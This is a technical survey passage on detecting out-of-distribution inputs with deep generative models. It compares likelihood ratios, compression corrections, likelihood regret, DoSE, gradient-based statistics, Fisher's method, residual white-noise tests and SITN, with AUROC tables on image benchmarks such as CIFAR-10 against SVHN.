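In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) train a reference model with the same architecture as the main model, but add random errors to its training data. Each pixel value or character has a probability, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, of being replaced with a different one. This damages the patterns specific to the training data but is meant to preserve general statistics, such as how much of an image is empty.

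They assume that an input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, which are independent. The log-ratio between the main model and the background model $p_{\theta_0}$ then splits in two:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}.$$

If both models fit the background equally well, the first term is close to zero and only the semantic part affects the score.

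Ren and colleagues first applied the method to DNA. They trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and used 60 classes discovered after 2016 as outliers. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria, and had an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood ratio was nearly independent of that share and had an AUROC of 0.755.

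With PixelCNN++ on images, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But Ren and colleagues tuned the error rate and a penalty on large network weights on other outliers, using NotMNIST letters for the first pair and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs for the second. They add that simulated outliers can replace real ones for tuning.

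One of their comparisons suggests that the ratio's success depends on more than the two training distributions. They also trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary images from perturbed ones. An ideal classifier's log-odds would equal the log-ratio of the two densities, so it should detect the same outliers. But the trained classifier's AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST was 0.455. Digits belong to neither class, so both detectors had to extrapolate, and the pair of generative models extrapolated in a way that was far more useful for detecting outliers.

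Schirrmeister and colleagues instead used a reference flow trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a general image collection. This flow ranks images by likelihood in almost the same order as a flow trained on CIFAR-10, so the likelihood ratio removes most of what the two models share. The method needs a large set of general images in addition to the training data. It extends to text, with a general language model as the reference.

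### Why the entropy cancels

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the success of these ratios with the same decomposition into mismatch and entropy that they used to explain the original failure. For outliers from a distribution $Q$ and a reference distribution $R$ with density $r$,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right] &= -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R) + H(Q) \\ &= D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).\end{aligned}$$

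The low entropy of simple outliers raises their average log-likelihood under both models by the same amount, so it drops out of the ratio. The same happens for the in-distribution $P$. In-distribution inputs therefore score higher on average when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) > D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

This holds if the main model fits $P$ well and $Q$ badly, and the reference doesn't fit $Q$ much worse than $P$. A reference that fits the outliers very badly gives them low likelihoods, which raises their likelihood ratios and makes them look in-distribution.

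The cancellation is complete only when $w = 1$. Any other weight leaves $(1-w)\,[H(Q)-H(P)]$ in the difference between the two average scores.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best test between two known distributions is a threshold on their likelihood ratio. If in-distribution inputs have density $p$ and outliers have density $q$, no test with the same false alarm rate detects more outliers than a threshold on $p(x)/q(x)$. The earlier result that a density threshold is best for evenly spread outliers is the special case in which $q$ is constant.

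The guarantee applies only if $p$ is the true in-distribution density and the reference is the true density of the outliers. A background model, a compressor and a model of general images are not models of the outliers a detector will receive, so the lemma does not guarantee that any of them will help.

A poorly chosen reference can make detection worse than using the likelihood alone. For example, if the in-distribution data come from the earlier Gaussian, with 3,072 coordinates of standard deviation 1, and the reference is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, the log-ratio is $1.5\lVert x\rVert^2$ plus a constant. The test therefore rejects points near the centre, and it detects outliers with standard deviation 0.5 almost perfectly. But outliers with standard deviation 2 lie about 111 from the centre, twice as far as in-distribution points, so they score higher than practically all in-distribution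 points, even though the likelihood alone would have rejected them.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found a similar dependence in real images. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and varied the brightness of the CelebA faces they used as outliers. With a reference trained on randomly perturbed images, the AUROC rose from 0.010 for faces at 20 percent of normal brightness to 0.333 at normal brightness and 0.870 at 180 percent. With a reference trained on blurred images, it fell from 0.941 for the darkest faces to 0.004 for the brightest.

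### Refitting the model to one input

Ratios and compression are less reliable with VAEs. In *Likelihood Regret* (2020), Xiao, Yan and Amit trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, and the background ratio reached an AUROC of only 0.265 against SVHN. Correcting the likelihood with PNG compression reached 0.912 on SVHN but 0.032 on random noise, which the likelihood alone detected perfectly. The average likelihoods of photographs and noise differ only about a third as much under the VAE as under Glow, and noise is so hard to compress that the correction outweighs this difference.

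Their alternative, likelihood regret, uses a refitted version of the same VAE as the reference:

1. Estimate the input's log-likelihood with the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder to maximise the evidence lower bound for this one input.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate.
4. Reject the input if the gain is large.

A VAE should already be close to its best on familiar inputs, so refitting its encoder to one of them should raise the likelihood only slightly. Using this gain as the score gave an AUROC of 0.988 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.201 and 0.193 for the likelihood. The result for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was weaker, at 0.714. Keeping the decoder fixed is essential. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the whole VAE, the AUROC against SVHN fell to 0.195, because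 a VAE with all its parameters free to change can fit almost any single image.

Xiao and colleagues interpret regret as a ratio of two likelihoods. But refitting the encoder doesn't change the VAE's density, which depends only on the decoder and the distribution from which the VAE draws hidden vectors. For any distribution $q$ over hidden vectors $z$,

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x, q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big),$$

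where ELBO is the evidence lower bound and $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the distribution of the hidden vectors that could have produced $x$. Subtracting one bound from the other removes $\log p_\theta(x)$ for every image, not just on average. The regret is the reduction in the KL term, so it measures how badly the trained encoder approximates the right hidden vectors. The practical version estimates each likelihood from several sampled hidden vectors. With enough samples, both estimates would approach $\log p_\theta(x)$ and the regret would shrink towards zero.

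Refitting is also slow. Choi, Yoon and colleagues measured about 2.5 images per second, compared with about 110 for their own approximation, ROSE. It estimates how strongly the model would change if the test image joined the training data, using

$$g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, and $F$ is the average of $g\,g^\top$ over training images. ROSE computes this separately for each layer, scales the results and takes the largest. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, ROSE reached 0.907 against SVHN and 0.778 against CelebA, while regret reached 0.953 and 0.682. ROSE also works with flows, but its results vary. With Glow, it reached 0.940 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.562 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

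### The cost on easy pairs

A correction that helps when simple outliers score too high can do harm when the likelihood already works. Kamkari and colleagues tested compression and background ratios with their flow, and Kim and Yoon tested compression and a likelihood ratio with ResFlow. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Outliers | Kamkari: likelihood | Compression | Ratio | Kim and Yoon: likelihood | Compression | Ratio |
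|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 |

When the training data are simpler than the outliers, the entropy difference helps the single-threshold test, and the correction removes that help. If the model in the earlier example were trained on house numbers instead, it might use 6,300 bits for the house number and 12,500 for the photograph. The likelihood would then separate the two images by 6,200 bits in the right direction. With the same compressed lengths as before, the corrected scores would be 700 and −300, so the gap would shrink to 1,000 bits. Weighting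 the compressed length by more than about 1.19 would reverse the order. Only weights between 0.63 and 1.19 rank the two images correctly under both models, and real images vary around these values.

Kamkari and colleagues varied the weight on two pairs of datasets, CIFAR-10 with SVHN and FashionMNIST with MNIST, training on each dataset in turn. Weights that improved detection of simple outliers worsened detection of complex ones, and the best weight differed between pairs. A user without examples of outliers can't tell which weight to choose.

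The size of the loss is less certain, especially for ratios. Kamkari and colleagues' ratio reaches only 0.299 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where Ren and colleagues report 0.931 with PixelCNN++, so the flow-based version failed even on a pair the method was meant to fix. The flow-based ratio's four results for colour images also reappear unchanged in the table for generated images. Real and generated images have very different likelihoods, so one set was probably copied by mistake. Kamkari and colleagues say they used the best weights, but a weight of zero would have restored the likelihood's 0.987 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. They also say that Ren and colleagues tuned the weight, but the original ratio fixes it at 1.

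Kim and Yoon's results confirm that corrections can worsen detection, but on different dataset pairs. Their corrections lose little when the model is trained on SVHN but fail badly when it is trained on MNIST, where Kamkari and colleagues found only a small loss. Kamkari and colleagues also adapted a ratio designed for diffusion models to their own diffusion model. It too works much better in one direction, reaching 0.829 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.326 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the diffusion model's likelihood alone reaches 0.996.

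### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Yoon's own method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), is meant to work in both directions. Their earlier experiment added noise only to the outliers, which a deployed detector can't do because it doesn't know which inputs are outliers. SPEM instead adds some noise to every input, and more to those that look less like the training data:

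1. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and store its internal features.
2. Find the highest cosine similarity, $s$, between the test image's features and the stored ones.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4(1-s)$ to the test image, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
4. Reject the noisy image if the flow gives it a low log-likelihood.

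An image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels out of 256. With a similarity of 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.16, or about 41 levels.

Kim and Yoon also gave the flow only the noise, without the image, and for this version they reduced the factor from 0.4 to 0.1. In another comparison, they used the similarity alone.

| Trained on | Outliers | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
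|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The noise-only version matches or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs that Kim and Yoon tested. They conclude that the likelihood ranking depends mainly on entropy and not on what the images show. The result does show how strongly noise affects a flow's likelihood. Making the noise four times as strong adds 2 bits of entropy per pixel value, or 6,144 bits per image, nearly twice the house number's 3,300-bit advantage in the earlier example.

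It does not show that the flow helps to detect outliers. In the noise-only version, the flow receives no information about the image except the strength of the noise, which depends entirely on the similarity. If stronger noise always lowers the likelihood, the flow can at best reproduce the similarity's ranking. Accordingly, the noise-only version does not beat the similarity alone on any of the ten pairs. The information that separates house numbers from photographs comes from a classifier trained on ImageNet, which the other likelihood-based methods in the comparison did not use. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this difference and do not claim that SPEM beats the similarity alone.

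Their analysis also suggests why discarding the image can help. If the noise is weak and the log-likelihood is smooth enough, this roughly removes the original difference in average log-likelihood between in-distribution inputs and outliers. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, that difference favours the outliers, so removing it helps detection.

To test whether the flow can contribute, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers only slightly higher for in-distribution images. These similarities alone had an AUROC of 0.76, while SPEM reached 0.816 against CIFAR-10, 0.819 against CIFAR-100 and 0.785 against CelebA, so the flow did contribute. But the flow was trained on SVHN, and its likelihood alone has an AUROC of at least 0.995 on all three pairs. Compared with that, adding noise according to a weak similarity signal lowered the AUROC by 0.18 to 0.21.

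On MNIST digits with 15 kinds of artificial damage, SPEM matched or beat the similarity where the damage changed the images' entropy, but the similarity did better on geometric distortions, which largely preserve entropy. Kim and Yoon also compared SPEM with a nearest-neighbour detector that uses the same ResNet features and no density model. SPEM did at least as well on seven of the ten pairs, but the nearest-neighbour detector did clearly better when the outliers were simpler than the training data.

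## Testing several statistics together

The dual-threshold rule sets separate cutoffs for the likelihood and the LID, so it accepts any combination of values that passes both. Other detectors combine several statistics into a single score. These detectors can reject an input because its values rarely occur together, or because several of them are slightly unusual.

### Density of states estimation

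A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, the log-density of the latent vector and the log-determinant from the change-of-variables formula. An outlier can have unusual values of both that cancel in the sum. Morningstar and colleagues therefore look at the terms as well as the total. They call their method density of states estimation (DoSE), after the quantity in statistical physics that counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of, say, energy. It works as follows:

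1. Train a density model, holding back a tenth of the training data.
2. Compute the chosen statistics for every training input.
3. Fit a density, or a boundary, to these values.
4. Score a new input by how common its own values are under that fit.
5. Set the threshold on the scores of the held-out inputs, as for the likelihood alone.

For Glow, the test uses three statistics: the log-likelihood and its two terms. For a VAE, it uses five: an estimate of the log-likelihood, the decoder's average log-likelihood for the input, and three measures of the encoder's distribution over hidden vectors.

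Step 3 has two versions. The first fits a kernel density estimate to each statistic separately, by averaging small Gaussian bumps centered on the training values. It then adds up the log-densities, which treats the statistics as independent. The second version rescales the statistics to remove their correlations and fits a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the training points in the joint space.

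Testing statistics together rather than separately matters when they are correlated. Suppose the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood have equal spread, and after rescaling each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 they follow a joint Gaussian with correlation 0.9. An outlier has the values 1.5 and −1.5. Each value lies within the central 95 percent of its own distribution, so separate tests at that level accept the outlier. The typicality test also accepts it, because the sum of the terms is exactly average. But in-distribution inputs with a high value of one term nearly always have a high value of the other. The difference between the terms has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the outlier's difference of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. Fewer than one in-distribution input in a billion has a difference that extreme.

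The kernel density version would miss this outlier because all three of its statistics look normal. It would also rank the outlier as more typical than an ordinary input with values of 1.5 and 1.5, whose log-likelihood is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Only the SVM version uses the pair of values together.

These are the AUROCs that Morningstar and colleagues report for Glow:

| Trained on | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, kernel density | DoSE, SVM |
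|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.008 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |

Nalisnick and colleagues had found that no likelihood threshold could separate CelebA from CIFAR-10, and they blamed the generative models. However, plotting the two terms against each other visibly separates the CIFAR-10 photographs from the CelebA faces, although the sums of the terms overlap. The SVM version does better than the kernel density version on this pair, as expected if the terms are correlated.

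DoSE hardly helps with CIFAR-100, and it detects upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs barely better than chance (AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.523). Yet with the CelebA model, the SVM version detects mirrored faces with an AUROC of 0.985. Faces are nearly symmetrical, so the SVM version may be responding to some regularity in how the photographs were taken or processed.

Without outliers to test on, a user can't know which statistics will be informative, so Morningstar and colleagues checked how much harm useless ones do. With FashionMNIST against MNIST, adding 10,000 statistics of pure noise lowered the AUROC by only about 1 percent. That noise gives the total score a standard deviation of about 71 nats, so the digits' scores must have been hundreds of nats away from the clothing's. Pairs that DoSE barely separates would not have this margin. Misleading statistics, on which every outlier gets the most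 typical value possible, noticeably worsened detection after about 100 were added to the kernel density version or about 20 to the SVM version.

Replications have found smaller gains. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) ran DoSE with the original three statistics on their own Glow model of CIFAR-10. It scored 0.782 against SVHN, while the typicality test scored 0.862 on the same model. With a continuous flow, Bomatter and colleagues got 0.802 for the kernel density version and 0.790 for typicality, and both did worse than guessing against CelebA. In their experiments, DoSE, like the typicality test, also wrongly ranked CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds among the most unusual images. One of its statistics is the likelihood itself, so an extreme likelihood lowers any image's score.

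### The gradient statistic

Bergamin and colleagues wanted statistics that can be computed for any differentiable generative model. They combine the typicality statistic with the gradient statistic $g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x)$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. ROSE computes this statistic for each layer, but Bergamin and colleagues compute it for all the model's parameters at once. The statistic comes from the score test that C. R. Rao published in 1948.

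$F$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to invert. Bergamin and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which they estimate as the average squared gradient for each parameter over the training data. This rescaling is crude but necessary, because with a hierarchical VAE the plain length of the gradient gives an AUROC of 0.807 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.101 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. The rescaled statistic reaches 0.986 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

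### Fisher's method

The two statistics have different scales, so the next step turns each into a p-value, the share of held-out in-distribution inputs whose statistic is at least as large. Fisher's method, from 1925, then combines $k$ p-values into

$$X^2 = -2\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j.$$

If the tests are independent, $X^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom for in-distribution inputs. For two tests, the combined p-value is then $P(1 - \ln P)$, where $P = p_1 p_2$.

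Suppose two tests give an input p-values of 0.06 and 0.08. Neither test would reject it at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but the product is 0.0048, $X^2$ is 10.7 and the combined p-value is 0.030, so the combination rejects it. If the p-values are instead 0.01 and 0.90, the combined p-value is 0.051, so the combination accepts an input that the first test alone would have rejected.

When the tests are dependent, the formula counts some of the evidence twice. In the extreme case where both tests always return the same p-value, two values of 0.05 combine to 0.017, although 5 percent of in-distribution inputs have p-values at least that low on both tests. A detector designed for a 5 percent false alarm rate then has a rate of 9.3 percent. If one p-value is always 1 minus the other, the rate falls to 1.8 percent. Setting the threshold on the combined scores of held-out inputs corrects the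 rate in both cases, but it doesn't add the information that an independent test would provide.

Bergamin and colleagues argue that their two statistics are independent. The correlation between them was −0.014 for a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, but the Gaussian example shows that a correlation near zero does not establish independence. If the model's only parameters are the means of the coordinates, the gradient statistic of one input is $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which determines the typicality statistic, half the absolute difference between $\lVert x\rVert^2$ and $d$. Their correlation is still close to zero in high dimensions, because the typicality statistic rises as $\lVert x\rVert^2$ moves away from its average in either direction. In this example, Fisher's method with a nominal rate of 5 percent would reject about 7 percent of in-distribution inputs. Better evidence for independence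 is that the combined values for FashionMNIST images followed the predicted chi-squared curve.

With the same Gaussian, each statistic can miss inputs that the other detects. An input exactly at the centre has a gradient statistic of zero, the least suspicious value possible, but the typicality test rejects it. For the opposite case, Bergamin and colleagues use a batch of two inputs whose coordinates have ordinary sizes but are all positive. Their likelihoods are typical, but their gradients point the same way and add up. In 3,072 dimensions, the gradient statistic therefore averages about 10,055, which is 25 standard deviations above the average of 6,144 for in-distribution pairs.

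On single images, the AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Outliers | Model | Typicality | Gradient | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Glow | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 |

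Combining helps most when both statistics already work fairly well. In the second row, the typicality test is slightly worse than guessing, and including it lowers the score by 0.05. For a hierarchical VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CelebA faces as outliers, the gradient statistic scored 0.671 alone but 0.548 when combined with typicality, which scored 0.401 alone.

The results also depend on which checkpoint of a model is used. Bergamin and colleagues saved two checkpoints of a Glow model during the same training run, and both fit CIFAR-10 equally well. Against SVHN, the gradient statistic reached 0.794 with one and 0.689 with the other. A user could not have identified the better detector by comparing the checkpoints' likelihoods on held-out data.

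### Gradients layer by layer

A single gradient statistic can depend almost entirely on a few parts of the network. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, found that gradient lengths differ between layers by orders of magnitude. They therefore compute one statistic for each layer $j$, with parameters $\theta_j$:

$$f_j(x) = \left\lVert \nabla_{\theta_j} \log p_\theta(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

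They fit a Gaussian to the logarithm of each $f_j$ on held-out images and score a new image by the sum of its log-densities. Their Glow model has 1,353 layers, so each image gets 1,353 statistics. The full Fisher matrix for its 44 million parameters would take about 7,700 terabytes. Within each layer, they replace it with a multiple of the identity matrix because the diagonal entries they sampled were about five times as large as the others.

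Gradients with respect to the parameters also avoid Le Lan and Dinh's objection to likelihoods, that density depends on the coordinates used to describe an image. Converting an image from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changes its log-density by an amount that depends on the image but not on the model's parameters, so the change drops out of the gradient. For 20 CIFAR-10 images, Dauncey and colleagues calculated changes in log-density of between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, compared with an average gap of 1.07 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model. The gradient is unchanged for one fixed model written in both coordinate systems, but a network trained afresh on the converted images could learn something different.

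Dauncey and colleagues tested every ordered pair of five colour image datasets: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs. With Glow, their gradient-based method had an average AUROC of 0.852 over the 20 pairs, compared with 0.726 for the typicality test. Combining the same gradients by Fisher's method, with two-sided p-values, gave an average of 0.790.

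Density fitting beat Fisher's method on all 20 pairs, but a single pair accounts for 44 percent of the gap in average AUROC. On that pair, which used the ImageNet model with traffic signs as outliers, the AUROC was 0.997 for density fitting and 0.448 for Fisher's method. Without it, the averages are 0.844 for density fitting and 0.808 for Fisher's method.

Dauncey and colleagues suggest that density fitting copes better with the correlation between neighbouring layers. But both versions treat the layers as independent, so the comparison can't show the benefit of modelling dependence. Density fitting may also do better because it gives extreme values more weight. A layer whose statistic is 5 standard deviations from its mean adds 25 times as much to the density score as a layer 1 standard deviation away, but only about 12.5 times as much to Fisher's score. Density fitting will therefore detect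 outliers more easily if they disturb a few layers severely. Bergamin and colleagues found the opposite ranking with their two statistics. On FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Fisher's method beat kernel densities in eight of ten comparisons, perhaps because it uses the fact that only large values are suspicious.

The layer-wise gradients also fail on some dataset pairs. With Glow, the AUROC against CelebA is 0.516 for the CIFAR-10 model and 0.300 for the ImageNet model. Results are weaker overall with diffusion models, where the gradients average 0.726 and typicality averages 0.704. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the gradients reach only 0.557, while typicality reaches 0.901. Computing a diffusion model's full likelihood bound takes about a minute per image, so Dauncey and colleagues used only one of its thousand terms for both methods. That term measures how well the model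 recovers an image from a very slightly noisy copy.

### Testing whether the leftovers are noise

Another approach tests whether the model has captured all the structure in an input. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use an autoregressive model to predict each pixel value from the earlier ones, subtract the prediction, and divide by the usual size of the error. If the model is perfect and the image is in-distribution, these residuals are white noise, meaning they are uncorrelated with one another. If the image is unfamiliar, the residuals still contain structure. For example, when a model trained on CIFAR-10 predicts a face, the face remains visible in the residuals, more so than with a model trained on faces.

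To measure this structure, they apply the Box–Pierce test from the study of time series:

$$Q = d\sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^{\,2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of residuals and $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between residuals $l$ places apart. A 32-pixel row of a colour image has 96 values, so residuals 96 places apart belong to vertical neighbours. Wang and colleagues include only distances that are multiples of 96, because the other distances contributed mostly random variation. With ten distances, $Q$ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 4.5 if the residuals are white noise. In an image with 3,072 values, a correlation of 0.1 at one distance adds about 31 to $Q$.

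The test can catch outliers that a check of overall size would miss. Suppose the first two residuals are a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$, and the rest alternate between these two values. Their average square is exactly 1, as expected for white noise, but residuals two places apart are identical.

Wang and colleagues also ran the test with a multivariate Gaussian instead of the deep network. The two-sided column below gives results for a test that rejects inputs whose likelihoods are far from the in-distribution median in either direction, much like the typicality test.

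| Trained on | Outliers | Deep model: likelihood | Two-sided | White noise | Gaussian: likelihood | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
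| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

The Gaussian's likelihood fails on the same pairs as the deep model's, so the reversed ranking is not specific to deep networks. With the white-noise test, the Gaussian beats the deep model on five of the six pairs. A Gaussian models only the pixels' means and the linear correlations between them, so a detector can do well on these benchmarks without recognising anything in the pictures.

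For a harder test, Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images as outliers after removing the vehicles and all animals except insects, so that no category overlapped with CIFAR-10. The AUROC of the white-noise test dropped to 0.58 with the deep autoregressive model and 0.60 with the Gaussian. It rose to 0.84 when they first subtracted a VAE's reconstruction from each image and tested what remained. The white-noise test no longer consistently beat the plain likelihood on artificial images, where the in-distribution images blended two categories and each outlier clearly belonged to one of them.

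### Testing a flow's noise vector

Bomatter and colleagues' test of whether a flow's latent vector looks like Gaussian noise is called Signal in the Noise (SITN). It combines two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the coordinates as $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(D)}$ and compares them with the cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ of a standard Gaussian:

$$A = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln \Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1 - \Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

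One statistic grows if the coordinates have the wrong average, spread or shape. The other is the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum divided by its mean. White noise has the same expected power at all frequencies, but random variation makes this ratio about 1. Repeating patterns raise it. The vector of 3,072 ones, which passes a test of length, has all its power at a single frequency and a ratio of about 55.

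SITN converts each statistic into its quantile among held-out in-distribution inputs and takes the larger of the two. This rule is more sensitive than Fisher's method to inputs with one extreme statistic, and less sensitive to inputs with two moderately unusual ones. If the statistics are independent, the earlier p-values of 0.01 and 0.90 give a combined p-value of 0.020 instead of Fisher's 0.051, while 0.06 and 0.08 give 0.116 instead of 0.030. In Bomatter and colleagues' experiments, replacing the maximum with kernel densities lowered the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 model by 0.03 against SVHN and by 0.06 against CelebA.

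With a flow trained on CelebA, SITN reaches 0.910 against CIFAR-10 and 0.986 against SVHN, while DoSE reaches 0.717 and 0.776 on the same model. Over 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, SITN averages 0.85 and DoSE averages 0.78. The largest gains are on damage that leaves the likelihood nearly normal, such as JPEG compression (0.97 versus 0.65). SITN does worst on reduced contrast, where it scores 0.60, below both DoSE (0.70) and typicality (0.69). SITN does not use the likelihood, and it takes almost no computation once the flow has produced the latent vector.

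### How resizing changes the results

CelebA faces are easy outliers in some papers and hard ones in others. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, Morningstar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.914 with the likelihood alone, and Kamkari and colleagues 0.391. Bergamin and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the way researchers shrink the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. They scored the same faces with one Glow model after three common kinds of resizing:

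| Resizing method | Likelihood | Typicality | Gradient | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.656 | 0.540 |
| Lanczos | 0.756 | 0.622 | 0.787 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.929 | 0.939 |

The resizing methods differ mainly in how sharp they leave the image. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels without averaging, which probably makes each pixel harder to predict from the ones around it. The AUROC of Fisher's method varies by 0.40 across resizing methods, far more than the AUROC varies across the four statistics in any row.

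Statistics taken from diffusion models are just as sensitive to how images are resized. DiffPath, a 2024 detector by Heng, Thiery and Soh, measures the rate of change and curvature of the path along which a diffusion model turns an image into noise. According to Bomatter and colleagues, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to match the CelebA faces, and 0.502 when the faces were shrunk to match CIFAR-10. Enlarging a small photograph blurs it, so the near-perfect score came from distinguishing blurred images from sharp ones.

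## Setting two thresholds without examples of outliers, and what it costs

Someone who deploys a two-threshold rule usually has held-out in-distribution inputs but no outliers. They can use these inputs to measure how many false alarms each test raises, but not how many outliers it will catch. They therefore have to divide the permitted false alarms between the two tests without knowing which one the outliers will fail.

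### Adding up false alarms

Suppose the likelihood threshold and the LID threshold each reject 2.5 percent of in-distribution inputs. Let $A$ be the event that an input fails the likelihood test and $B$ the event that it fails the LID test. The rule rejects an input that fails either test, so its false alarm rate is

$$P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \cap B).$$

The overlap $P(A \cap B)$ is between 0 and 2.5 percent, so the combined rate is between 2.5 and 5 percent. If the tests are independent, the overlap is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.0625 percent, and the combined rate is 4.94 percent.

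The rate reaches 5 percent when no in-distribution input fails both tests. This is always the case for the two limits of the typicality test, since no likelihood is both too high and too low. It is probably also nearly the case for likelihood and LID. Plain photographs tend to have high likelihoods and low LIDs, so an in-distribution image that fails the LID test will seldom fail the likelihood test.

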